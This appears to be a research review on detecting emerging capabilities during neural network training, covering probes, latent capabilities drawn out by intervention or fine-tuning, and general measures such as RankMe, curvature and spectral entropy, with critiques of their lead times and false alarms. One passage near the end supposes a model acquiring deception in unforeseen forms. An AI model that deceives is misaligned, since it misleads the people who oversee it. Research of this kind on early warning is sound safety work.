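Subject–verb agreement would be a good case for measuring both when internal features form and when the matching behaviour appears. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Pythia learns agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens, and harder cases, with a distracting clause between subject and verb, by about 4 billion. Pythia has six public checkpoints from 128 million to 4 billion tokens. Researchers could train a crosscoder on all six and use its reconstruction weights to date the features for each kind of agreement, whether or not those features affect the answers yet. They could then compare those dates with the scores on the matching questions. Detecting a lead as short as the one Aoyama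 and Wilcox found would again require a new training run with more frequent checkpoints.

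## Information that is present before the model can use it

Unlike the measure of importance in the crosscoder studies, a probe can detect a feature that does not yet affect the model's answers. But people easily confuse finding information inside a network with two stronger results.

A probe may recover the carry from the activations of a model that is learning to add, even if the model doesn't use the carry. The model uses it only if changing that part of the activations changes its answers, and it may use the carry before it can add. The model has a latent capability for addition if some intervention, such as amplifying a direction in its activations, makes it add correctly at a checkpoint where ordinary prompts fail.

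### Quiet features

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks that have standard algorithms, including binary arithmetic and several kinds of graph search. On six of the tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped suddenly. They saw similar drops within single training runs. No model went through its training data more than once, so these plateaus cannot come from the competition with memorised answers that delays generalisation in modular addition.

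Because the algorithms are known, Naidu and colleagues could list the intermediate results a model would probably need, such as the carry at each position in addition. Breadth-first search visits the points of a graph in order of distance from a starting point, so its intermediate results include the queue of points waiting to be visited. The researchers trained linear probes for each result at every layer and position, using 10,000 examples that the model had not trained on, and ran the same probes on a network with random weights as a baseline.

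Several of these intermediate results, including the carries in addition and multiplication and the queue in breadth-first search, became recoverable while the loss was still flat or falling slowly. Naidu and colleagues call them quiet features. In arithmetic, the features for the first few positions of the answer usually formed first. The study plots the timing as curves but doesn't state when each feature began to form, so it supports an order of events but gives no lead time or lead ratio.

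Naidu and colleagues suggest that the features don't affect behaviour at first because having only some of the required information doesn't improve performance on these tasks. Binary addition shows how this could work. Each bit of the sum depends on one bit from each number and on the carry. Suppose a model has the carry and the first number's bit, and both are 1. The sum bit is 0 if the second number's bit is 0, and 1 if it is 1, so the model can still do no better than chance. Its loss on the sum bit stays at 0.69 until it has all three values.

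### Removing a feature

To find out whether models use these features, Naidu and colleagues moved each activation x just far enough that the probe could no longer distinguish the two possible values:

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

Here w is the probe's direction and b is its offset. On the new activation x*, the probe gives each value a probability of exactly one half. The table compares the model's loss after this change with its loss after removing a random direction.

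| Task | Feature removed | Original loss | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 16 bits | First operand | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | First operand | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
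| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

In a model doing 16-bit addition, removing the carry direction multiplied the loss by about 40 million, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. Even so, the loss rose to only 0.031. If that is the usual average per token, the model still gave the correct bit an average probability of about 97 per cent. The model uses the carry direction, but it may keep some of the same information elsewhere.

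The first operand is the bit of the first number that the model needs for its next output. Removing it had no effect at 16 bits, but removing it at 32 bits raised the loss above the level of guessing. A probe may therefore find a direction that doesn't affect one model's answers, even if the matching direction is essential in a model trained on longer sums.

Naidu and colleagues do not state how far training had gone in the models they ablated, but the addition model's loss before ablation was below one billionth, so it was well past the plateau. The losses before ablation were also low in the other tasks, which suggests that those models had been through the drop too. The ablations therefore do not show that a model on the plateau was using the carry, or that the early carry feature developed into the one the finished model relies on.

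Researchers could penalise a model during the plateau for keeping the carry in a form that a linear probe can detect, then see whether the loss drops later than it does without the penalty. This test would resemble the one Chen and colleagues ran on grammar. It would be more useful than ablating the model on the plateau, when it has almost no performance to lose.

Such a test matters even more because many quiet features faded after the drop, meaning that probes recovered them less well from the models with the largest computing budgets. Naidu and colleagues think these models may have learned other representations, but did not investigate. They compared separate models with different budgets, so the fading may not happen within a single run.

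If the early feature later disappears, it is not simply an unfinished version of the final mechanism. The carry might still be present in a form that linear probes cannot detect, or the model might use a method that does not need it. A temporary feature could still be a useful warning if it reliably came before the drop, but researchers who work backwards from a finished model would never find it.

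### Probes just before the score rises

Billa probed his models at the last checkpoint before each one reached 50 per cent accuracy. His probes used the final layer's activations to predict each correct token of the answer. The probes scored higher than the models on all eight tasks and at all five model sizes he probed. He concludes that the models contained the information before they could use it.

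However, the probe's score is per token, while the model's is for whole answers. For his smallest model at the middle difficulty level, the table converts the probe's score to a whole-answer score, assuming that errors on different tokens are independent.

| Task | Tokens in the answer | Probe accuracy per token | Implied accuracy on whole answers | Model's accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
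| Copying | 5 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Sorting | 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Modular arithmetic | 1 or 2 | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Addition | 2 or 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Multiplication | Usually 2 or 3 | 0.76 | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.44 |

Most of the gap disappears for addition and multiplication, two of the three tasks that Billa classes as hard. Hard tasks are where an early warning would be most useful. A gap remains for the other four tasks, although the implied figures would be somewhat lower if the answers include spaces, which are easy to predict.

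The probe's errors are unlikely to be independent, but the sorting result holds even in the worst case, where no two errors fall in the same answer. With 98 per cent accuracy across five tokens, the probe would still get 90 per cent of whole answers right, far above the model's 34 per cent. For copying, the same worst case leaves only 5 per cent correct. Billa tested each probe on just 40 examples, so that figure is too close to zero to mean much.

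His other two tasks have words as answers, which makes the probe's score even harder to interpret. In the parity task, the model writes ODD or EVEN, and the first letter determines the rest. A probe that picked the first letter at random and got the later letters right would get six of the two words' seven letters right on average, or 86 per cent. Billa's probe scored 87 per cent in the smallest model. In the task of comparing two numbers, where the answer is nearly always LESS or GREATER, the same strategy would score about 91 per cent, and the probe scored 94. Neither result is much evidence that the model had computed the answer.

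The simplest fix would be to report the model's own per-token accuracy at the same checkpoints. If the probe still scored higher, the model would contain information that did not yet appear in its outputs.

### Controls for probes

Billa warns that some probes score well even on a network with random weights. A random network still transforms its input in a consistent way, so a probe can learn to recover the answer from the result, especially when there are only a few possible answers. In that case, only the probe has learned the task. Naidu and colleagues measure this effect by also probing an untrained network, which is one of the strengths of their study.

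Another useful control is a classifier that sees only the text. *Before the Choice* (2026) used a probe to look for information inside a language model about where its choice between two actions would lead. The probe's accuracy was 0.020, while a baseline using seven features of the text and the choice the model made reached 0.195. Comparing the probe only with chance would not have been enough, because a somewhat better probe could have beaten chance without revealing anything beyond what was visible from outside.

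The same study also shows that negative results can be misleading. The first probe failed to find a representation of the outcome, even though the model could choose competently between the actions. A later check found that the probe was insensitive to the labels it was meant to distinguish, so its failure was not evidence that the information was absent.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can fit arbitrary answers. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of how models learn words, a probe matched nouns from the training data to the correct shapes 99.2 per cent of the time, against 11.5 per cent with shuffled labels. The models had clearly stored the pairs, but they did not generalise in the same way to new nouns. A developer who took the probe's score as a sign of a general ability would have raised a false alarm.

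### A lag in the output layer

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, made a fairer comparison. They gave Pythia models sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is". The probe classified the subject as singular or plural. Both tests had two options, so guessing scored 50 per cent on each.

In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the probe was close to perfect by step 512, while the model's own choices were still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers also stayed near chance. When dividing the data, He and colleagues kept prompts with the same noun together, so the probe could not succeed by memorising which nouns were plural. These results are much stronger evidence than Billa's that a model can contain an answer before expressing it, although they cover only one grammatical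 distinction.

They attribute part of the delay to the readout, the model's last table of weights, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the final activation h by that token's row w and adds up the products. The readout starts out random, like the rest of the network. The activations may therefore separate singular from plural subjects along one direction while the rows for "is" and "are" still differ along another, and the model will then choose between the two words no better than chance.

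To test whether the activations or the readout limited performance, He and colleagues combined the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In the 1-billion-weight model, the readout from step 1,000 predicted ordinary text from the activations at step 256 much better than the model's own readout did, lowering the loss by 1.50. An undeveloped readout was therefore limiting the model's predictions. But on the grammar task in the larger model, none of the intermediate readouts did better than chance with the activations from step 512, so the activations still had to change before an ordinary readout could use them.

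He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned at a quarter of the normal rate, the model's outputs took until step 2,048, rather than step 1,024, to catch up with a probe for how common the next token would be. The final losses were nearly the same. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, but the result suggests that a minor training choice can lengthen the probe's lead with little effect on the model's final performance.

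In Pythia, the readout changes most between steps 512 and about 1,600, which overlaps with the period when induction heads form. Some of the short leads in that period may therefore reflect the time the readout took to adjust. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score does not solve this problem, because the model calculates its probabilities from the same readout.

### Latent capabilities in image models

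Probes do not show whether a model could already perform a task if someone used it differently. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tested this with small image-generating models. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. They made the request with a list of numbers for colour and size instead of a sentence, and used a separate classifier to judge the generated pictures.

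With ordinary requests, some of the five runs reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while others failed. Park and colleagues then tried two other ways to get a small blue circle from the same checkpoints. In one, they added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request and subtracted the direction for "large". In the other, which they call overprompting, they asked for a much stronger blue than any in the training pictures. Both methods worked from about step 6,000 in every run.

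The researchers tried several strengths of each intervention, and for overprompting they reported the best result of five, so the interventions had more chances to succeed than the ordinary request. That advantage cannot explain the timing, because the same range of strengths failed at earlier checkpoints. Two quite different methods also began to work at about the same step, regardless of the random seed, so something probably changed in the models at that point.

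It is less clear that the full capability was already present. The shades of red and blue in training were quite similar, so a model that responded too weakly to the colour numbers might have drawn a purplish circle when asked for ordinary blue and a blue one when asked for an extreme blue. If so, overprompting compensated for the weak response, and the ordinary score jumped when the response became strong enough for the classifier to label the circle blue.

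Park and colleagues think the remaining delay comes mostly from the part of the model that interprets the request. When they replaced that part with the version from the final checkpoint, some runs produced small blue circles at about the same step as under the other interventions, but others did not. The first group of runs resembles the language models with an undeveloped readout, except that the bottleneck was at the input.

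They found longer delays in two other experiments. In one, they hid the colour word in half of the requests for red triangles during training, then asked for blue triangles. Overprompting succeeded after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In the other, they trained a model on celebrity photographs and asked for women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training set. An internal intervention began to work around step 500,000, but ordinary requests had not succeeded by step 2 million.

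| Task and early sign | Onset of the early sign | Behavioural onset | Lead time | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five tokens, probe (Billa's smallest model) | Step 600 or earlier | 700 | At least 100 | At least 1.17 |
| Singular or plural verb, probe (Pythia, 6.9 billion weights) | Step 512 or earlier | 1,000 or later | At least 488 | At least 1.95 |
| Small blue circles, intervention | About 6,000 | About 8,000, or never | About 2,000 or more | About 1.3 or more |
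| Blue triangles, overprompting | About 1,000 | After 2,000 in three of five runs | More than 1,000 | More than 2 |
| Women with hats, intervention | About 500,000 | Not by 2 million | More than 1.5 million | More than 4 |

Because of the checkpoint spacing, the true leads for copying and for verbs could be shorter.

For the image models, the early sign is a successful output. Overprompting needs no access to the network's internals, but in the circle experiment it revealed the capability as early as the internal intervention did. A developer could therefore get the same warning from a behavioural test with a wider range of prompts. Some runs never responded to ordinary requests, and a safety tester who used only those requests would have wrongly concluded that these models lacked the capability.

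### Drawing out an ability by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of one task, can also bring out an ability early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to forecast when language models would begin to succeed at a task without it. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. With ordinary prompts, the 3-billion-weight model performed at or near chance on four benchmarks throughout its training, but its later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning.

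More fine-tuning examples made the improvement appear at weaker checkpoints. Snell and colleagues fitted this relationship with the equation

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the model starts to improve on the task, and k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a forecast of the loss at which larger models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. The forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks.

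Snell and colleagues could forecast successfully from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to acquire the ability for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the other two benchmarks, they needed about half. These ratios of 1.9 to 4.3 compare models of different strength, so they are not lead ratios in the sense of the table above. The 3-billion-weight model never clearly acquired the abilities, and the forecasts were checked on the larger models. The method works only if models with the same pretraining loss perform about equally well whatever their size, which was true of the models tested.

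Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may teach the ability instead of revealing it. Snell and colleagues leave open whether it brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change already under way. The fine-tuning examples cannot have supplied the whole ability, because the same fine-tuning did little for weaker checkpoints. Probing the weaker and stronger checkpoints before fine-tuning could help identify what the stronger ones already had.

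## Measures that need no knowledge of the capability

Most of the internal measures described so far, such as restricted loss and the induction score, depend on knowing how a capability works. Someone watching for a capability with no known mechanism needs a measure they can compute without that knowledge.

General measures summarise a whole network, or its response to a batch of examples, in a single number. Several papers from 2026 report that these numbers change well before a network masters a task. The changes often come early, but similar changes also occur in networks that never master the task. Their timing is also a poor predictor of when the capability will appear.

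### What the measures compute

Effective rank is the number of directions that a model's activations really use. An activation may be a list of 128 numbers, but if the lists for 200 examples differ almost entirely along two directions, the effective rank is about 2. To calculate a version called RankMe, a researcher measures the spread of the activations along each direction and divides by the total to get shares, s_i. The formula is then:

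RankMe = exp(−Σ s_i ln s_i)

With four directions, it gives these values:

| Shares of the spread | RankMe |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 |

Spectral entropy is a closely related measure, calculated from each direction's share of the variance (the squared spread). It runs from 0, when the activations vary along one direction, to 1, when they vary equally along all of them. For activations of 128 numbers, a value of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 equally used directions and 0.61 to about 19.

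Curvature describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) measures it with the commutator defect. Xu updates the weights on batch A and then on batch B, goes back to the starting weights, and makes the two updates in the opposite order. If the slope is the same everywhere, both orders lead to the same weights. The defect is

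D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients (the slopes for each batch), and η is the step size. If both gradients halve while the curvature stays the same, the top of this fraction roughly halves and the bottom falls to a quarter, so the defect doubles. A rise can therefore mean that the gradients have become smaller, as they do when a network has fitted its training examples.

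The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how quickly the range of good weights narrows as the permitted loss gets smaller. Near the best weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², dividing ε by 100 also divides the area of these settings by 100, so λ is 1. If the loss is x², so that y has no effect, the area is divided by only 10, and λ is ½. A low LLC means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. In large networks, researchers estimate the LLC by moving the weights randomly around their current values and recording how much the loss rises.

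These measures need different amounts of information about the task. The commutator defect uses only ordinary training batches. Billa calculated RankMe separately from 200 examples of each task, so anyone using his version must know what the task is, though they need no theory of how the model solves it. They could also test the model on those examples directly.

### How early the signals appear

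The early collapse in Billa's models is a fall in RankMe. He trained each model size with three seeds. In all 54 combinations of a hard task, a model size and a seed, RankMe reached its lowest point before the capability appeared. The models learned some easy tasks too quickly for the lowest point to come first. Most could compare two-digit numbers within 300 steps, while RankMe was still falling.

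The collapse is over by about step 1,000, so the length of the lead depends mostly on how late the model learns the task. His smallest model learned the three levels of modular arithmetic at steps 3,200, 6,500 and 16,000, which gives leads of at least 2,200, 5,500 and 15,000 steps.

The reported lead of 49,000 steps in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model is long for the same reason. On the seven standard benchmarks, RankMe reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256, about as early as on the logical deduction problems. Billa found the deduction task by screening seven additional benchmarks for one that the model learned late, which favoured a long gap.

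Curvature rises closer to the change in behaviour. Xu trained two-layer transformers on six formulas modulo 97, with three seeds for each, and the models learned four of the formulas. In all 12 successful runs, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. Xu counted the defect as having risen once it exceeded both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu extended the method to two other tasks. In SCAN, the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each one. The defect rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised and in all 15 such Dyck runs listed.

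In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds. They measured spectral entropy every 200 steps and looked for a drop of more than 0.05 across five measurements. In every run, this drop came before test accuracy reached 99 per cent, by 1,020 steps on average.

Each row of the table shows one run, except the last, which shows the average of ten. The SCAN and Dyck runs appear twice because Xu dates generalisation in two ways.

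| Measure and task | Structure onset | Behavioural onset | Lead time | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe minimum, multiplication | 200 to 1,000 | 6,900 | 5,900 to 6,700 | 6.9 to 35 |
| Curvature, modular addition | 2,000 | 3,100 | 1,100 | 1.6 |
| Curvature, SCAN, 98% accuracy sustained | 700 | 6,500 | 5,800 | 9.3 |
| Curvature, SCAN, 95% accuracy first reached | 700 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 4.3 |
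| Curvature, Dyck, 98% accuracy sustained | 200 | 2,900 | 2,700 | 14.5 |
| Curvature, Dyck, 95% accuracy first reached | 200 | 600 | 400 | 3.0 |
| Spectral entropy, modular addition | About 13,340 | 14,360 | 1,020 | 1.08 |

The choice of threshold accounts for much of the lead on SCAN and Dyck. In Xu's main results, accuracy must reach 98 per cent in three evaluations in a row. Using the first time accuracy reaches 95 per cent instead cuts the average lead across three seeds from about 5,800 steps to 2,000 on SCAN, and from about 4,700 to 800 on Dyck. The stricter rule makes sense at the highest learning rate on Dyck, where accuracy crossed 98 per cent more than 80 times in a run. But a developer worried about a dangerous capability would want to know when the model first had most of it. Truong and colleagues' 99 per cent threshold has the same drawback, because accuracy was probably already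 climbing for part of those 1,020 steps.

RankMe and spectral entropy are nearly the same quantity, but they change differently during training. RankMe falls in the first thousand steps and recovers before the models learn the hard tasks. Spectral entropy falls throughout the plateau and continues to fall slowly after generalisation. The training data also differed. Billa's models saw new examples of eight tasks, while Truong and colleagues' models trained repeatedly on a fifth of one addition table. An observer of an unfamiliar run would therefore not know whether to look for a fall or a recovery as the sign of a coming capability.

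The papers by Billa, by Xu, and by Truong and colleagues are preprints with no journal or conference listed. Independent groups have not yet confirmed their findings that internal measures change before the capability appears.

### Signals without the capability

Xu's models never learned two of the six formulas, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, but in those runs the defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early level, well above the tenfold threshold. In successful runs it rose at least 513-fold, so the final size of the rise separates the two groups perfectly. However, Xu notes that the curves overlap early on, when a warning would be most useful. A higher threshold would remove these false alarms but shorten the lead.

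For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives among six runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them generalised. But these runs would support the measure only if the defect had also stayed below the threshold. The measure also gave no warning for one SCAN run, which generalised at step 2,500 without the defect ever meeting the onset rule.

Spectral entropy gave a false alarm in an MLP, a network without attention, that Truong and colleagues trained on addition modulo 41. The entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in the transformers, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They conclude that a collapse in entropy is not sufficient for generalisation. On the S5 task of combining rearrangements, their rule detected the collapse in advance in only five of ten runs, although all ten generalised. They attribute the misses to the detection window, which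 was long compared with the time these runs took to generalise.

In Pythia, too, RankMe's early collapse did not predict which model would learn the deduction problems. The measure followed the same early course in the 410-million-weight and 2.8-billion-weight models, with similar lowest values (6.8 and 7.8). But the smaller model's accuracy peaked at 28 per cent at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4 per cent, while the larger model's reached 50 per cent.

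Ranking the seven standard benchmarks by RankMe gave nearly the same order for the 160-million-weight and 2.8-billion-weight models at 71 of 72 checkpoints. Billa sees this similarity as an advantage, and suggests that a small model could be used to predict how a large model's internal geometry will develop. That may be so, but if the geometry develops in much the same way whatever the model learns, it cannot be used to predict which capabilities the larger model will gain.

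When he calculated how often each measure came first, he also excluded his smallest model's results on the hardest level of multiplication, which it never learned. His success rate therefore covers only tasks that models learned, so it cannot include false alarms.

The collapse's relation to the task is also unclear. For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to a minimum of about 2 at every model size. Billa suggests that this is the number of dimensions the task requires, because the numbers can be arranged in a circle, which needs two. But the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used several frequencies, each with its own two dimensions. The minimum also comes thousands of steps before Billa's models can do modular arithmetic.

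A simpler explanation is that a model first learns which characters are common in answers, and so responds to every question in much the same way. That would fit with the collapse being strongest near the output. In the eight-layer model, RankMe on modular arithmetic was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

### Forecasting the date

Early RankMe values did not predict the order in which Billa's models learned tasks of similar difficulty, and curvature is little better at predicting when a model will generalise. In two of Xu's SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the defect met the onset rule at step 1,500, but one model generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In a pair of Dyck runs, the defect rose at step 1,000 in one and step 13,500 in the other, but the run with the earlier rise generalised 15,000 steps after the other.

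Xu argues that, across learning rates, the lead time is roughly proportional to T^α, where T is the step at which the model generalises. The exponent α is 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Because α is above 1, the lead takes up a larger share of the time before generalisation in slower runs, reaching at least 95 per cent at the slowest learning rates.

An event at a nearly fixed early step would produce the same pattern. If the defect always rose at step 1,000, a run that generalised at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that generalised at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17. The SCAN results are close to this case, since generalisation occurred anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000, while the defect's onset stayed between steps 700 and 3,000.

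The fitted formula also fails for the slowest SCAN run. With C at 0.149, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for a model that generalised at step 115,000, which would put the warning before the start of training. An observer who has just seen the defect rise also does not know T, so they cannot use the formula directly to work out how long is left.

Truong and colleagues offer a formula that an observer could apply during a run. If H is the current spectral entropy, then

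steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The reported average error of 4.1 per cent and average notice of 12,370 steps describe different moments. The error is for a forecast made one step before generalisation, when an observer who predicted immediate generalisation would have been almost exactly right. The notice is counted from the first forecast that came within 20 per cent of the true time of generalisation, but nobody could have known then that the forecast was that accurate.

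An early forecast can be accurate simply because it is close to the average run length. At the starting entropy of about 0.78, the formula gives roughly 13,300 steps, and the average run took 14,360. A developer who had seen earlier runs could have made much the same forecast without measuring entropy. Truong and colleagues' 95 per cent interval is a better guide to the formula's accuracy. It extends 6,000 steps either way, which is about 40 per cent of an average run.

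The entropy gap, H − 0.609, predicted the time remaining better than six other measures, including the size of the weights, though its margin over the raw entropy was not clear. It accounts for about half of the variation in the time remaining. But the comparison did not include the number of steps already completed, which is known without extra measurement and rises as the time remaining falls.

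The threshold of 0.609 was set with hindsight as the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, so some runs must still have been above it at that point. In the ten main runs, entropy at generalisation ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, and in three of five repeat runs it was above 0.609. This contradicts the paper's claim that entropy falls below the threshold before generalisation in every run. The average lead of 1,020 steps is measured from the rapid drop in entropy, which is a separate event from crossing the threshold. On S5 the corresponding value was 0.655, so anyone using the formula on a new task would first need completed runs of that task to set the threshold.

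### Attempts to change the signal

Interventions could show whether these signals are part of the process that produces a capability. Xu took the 16 main directions in which the weights had moved during an earlier run, then trained again while weakening the part of each update that lay outside those directions. Removing all of that part prevented generalisation in all 12 runs. But confining the updates to 16 random directions also prevented generalisation, which is unsurprising in a network with about 290,000 weights.

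Partial suppression seems more informative. Weakening the rest of the update by 75 per cent delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps, while weakening everything outside sixteen random directions by the same amount had almost no effect. The random version is a weak control, though, because those directions contain hardly any of the gradient. Weakening everything else therefore shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor, and AdamW, the optimiser Xu used, largely cancels out such changes in scale.

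When the defect was raised directly, all 27 modular arithmetic runs still generalised at about the usual time. On Dyck, a single push to the weights brought generalisation forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push prevented generalisation within the training budget, while repeated noise brought it forward to about step 8,500. Xu calls this 32 per cent faster than the fastest unmodified run in that experiment, but that run took about 9,500 steps, so the gain is 11 per cent. Unmodified runs at the same learning rate in the main SCAN experiment generalised between steps 6,500 and 7,200, so the apparent gain from noise is smaller than the differences between unmodified runs.

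Truong and colleagues tried to stop entropy from falling by replacing 10 per cent of each example's activation with that of another example. This delayed generalisation from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average, with ten seeds in each group. When they also kept the size of the weights on its normal course, 28 of 30 runs generalised, at step 22,664 on average. This is good evidence that a change in the size of the weights did not cause the delay.

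The mixing experiment is weaker evidence that entropy has to fall. Mixing unrelated examples reduces the variance in every direction to about 82 per cent of its original value, so each direction's share of the total variance, and therefore the entropy, stays the same. Mixing certainly adds noise to each example, and noise alone could slow learning. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects are possible. They also report that mixing kept entropy above the threshold. All ten models in the basic mixing experiment still generalised, so if that report is right, crossing the threshold is not necessary for generalisation.

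### The local learning coefficient

The LLC has a better-developed theory behind it, and that theory explains why it may not give advance notice. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, treat memorisation and generalisation as two regions of the weights, or basins, that both fit the training data. The theory scores each basin by its free energy, which for n training examples is approximately

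F = nL + λ log n

where L is the loss. The basin with the lower score is preferred. If both fit the data equally well, that is the one with the lower LLC, and its advantage grows with the amount of data.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can be calculated exactly for a small network that squares its activations, under some technical conditions. Each hidden neuron with d inputs and p outputs adds (d + p − 1)/2 to the LLC, up to a ceiling. The neuron has d + p weights, but one is redundant because scaling up the input weights and scaling down the output weights to match leaves the function unchanged. A solution that needs fewer distinct neurons therefore has a lower LLC.

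This ranks the two solutions but does not say when training will move from one to the other. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimisation process and study it experimentally. They found that the LLC tracks the onset of generalisation in networks learning modular addition. Billa cites this as evidence that the LLC follows such transitions rather than predicting them, and he reads Hoogland and colleagues' results on small language models the same way.

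His own measurements also show no early signal. In his smallest model, the LLC peaked at about step 400 and then declined steadily, with no distinct change before the model learned the hard tasks. According to one of his captions, though, the LLC rose together with accuracy on modular arithmetic. He thinks the LLC did worse than RankMe because it averaged over eight tasks that the model learned at different times. This problem would be far worse in a language model, which learns many skills at once.

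A measure that changes at the same time as behaviour can still be useful. Cullen and colleagues estimate the LLC from training data alone, so it could indicate that a network has begun to generalise even if nobody has prepared a test.

### Larger pretraining runs

Xu has not tried the commutator defect on language models with billions of weights, and Truong and colleagues list a test on Pythia as future work. Billa did test two measures that need no task examples, the curvature of the loss and the height of the loss barriers between neighbouring checkpoints, on the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights. Neither gave a signal before the models gained a capability.

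*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a more promising measure for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers recorded each example's pathway, meaning which experts handled it at each layer, and counted the changes needed to turn one example's pathway into another's. The measure requires training examples, but no test questions or theory of how the model solves the examples.

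The pathways for related examples kept becoming more alike after the loss on those examples had levelled off. This happened in four subject areas, both for examples the model had memorised by step 125,000 and for others memorised by step 245,000. The researchers interpret it as a shift from handling each example separately to using shared computations that generalise. If they are right, something like the hidden progress in modular addition also happens in ordinary pretraining.

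However, the loss that levelled off was the training loss, and a model's benchmark scores can keep improving after it has memorised particular examples. The routing gives advance notice only if the pathways converge before those scores rise. If both happen together, the measure could stand in for a test that nobody has written, but it would give no earlier warning than that test.

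## Whether the pattern holds for capabilities nobody anticipated

General measures give false alarms even when researchers know which capability to expect, and they date its appearance poorly. A developer who did not anticipate the capability has less information, because there is no test to show whether an alarm was right. How useful the existing experiments are to that developer depends on whether the surprise is when the capability appears, what form it takes, or that it exists at all.

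### Date, form and existence

In nearly all the experiments on modular addition and induction heads, the researchers expected the capability but did not know when it would arrive. They knew the task and had a test for it, so an internal measure was useful only if it changed before the test score did.

A developer may also expect a kind of capability without knowing what form it will take. Someone who worries about deception, for example, cannot list every way a model might deceive. The experiments cover this situation only in a narrow sense, because the researchers had a complete list of the possible forms. Networks trained on modular addition settle on different frequencies, but an observer can check all 56. Similarly, the induction score finds induction heads wherever they are in the model.

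All of these experiments studied capabilities for which a test already existed. Without a test, researchers can date a capability's appearance in behaviour only afterwards, by writing one and running it on saved checkpoints. An internal signal may then be the first notice anyone gets, even if it arrives at the same time as the capability or a little later. Developers therefore need less advance warning from the signal, but will find it harder to work out what it means.

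### The argument for extending the pattern

The case for expecting the same pattern in unanticipated capabilities has four premises:

1. Every capability rests on some structure inside the network.
2. That structure forms gradually.
3. Researchers can measure its formation without knowing its purpose.
4. The measurable part forms early enough to leave time to act.

All four have to hold for the same capability. If each held for 80 per cent of capabilities, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41 per cent.

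Any capability that arises in training must involve some internal change, because two checkpoints that give different probabilities for the same text must have different weights. But that change may not be a structure researchers would recognise. It could be spread thinly across the whole network, or consist of existing parts becoming slightly more reliable. A capability can even appear with no change in the weights, when someone finds a better prompt or connects the model to a new tool. It is encouraging that researchers have found compact mechanisms behind several different capabilities, including modular addition and copying. But some BERT models learned much of their grammar without the usual attention structure, so watching for one mechanism can miss another.

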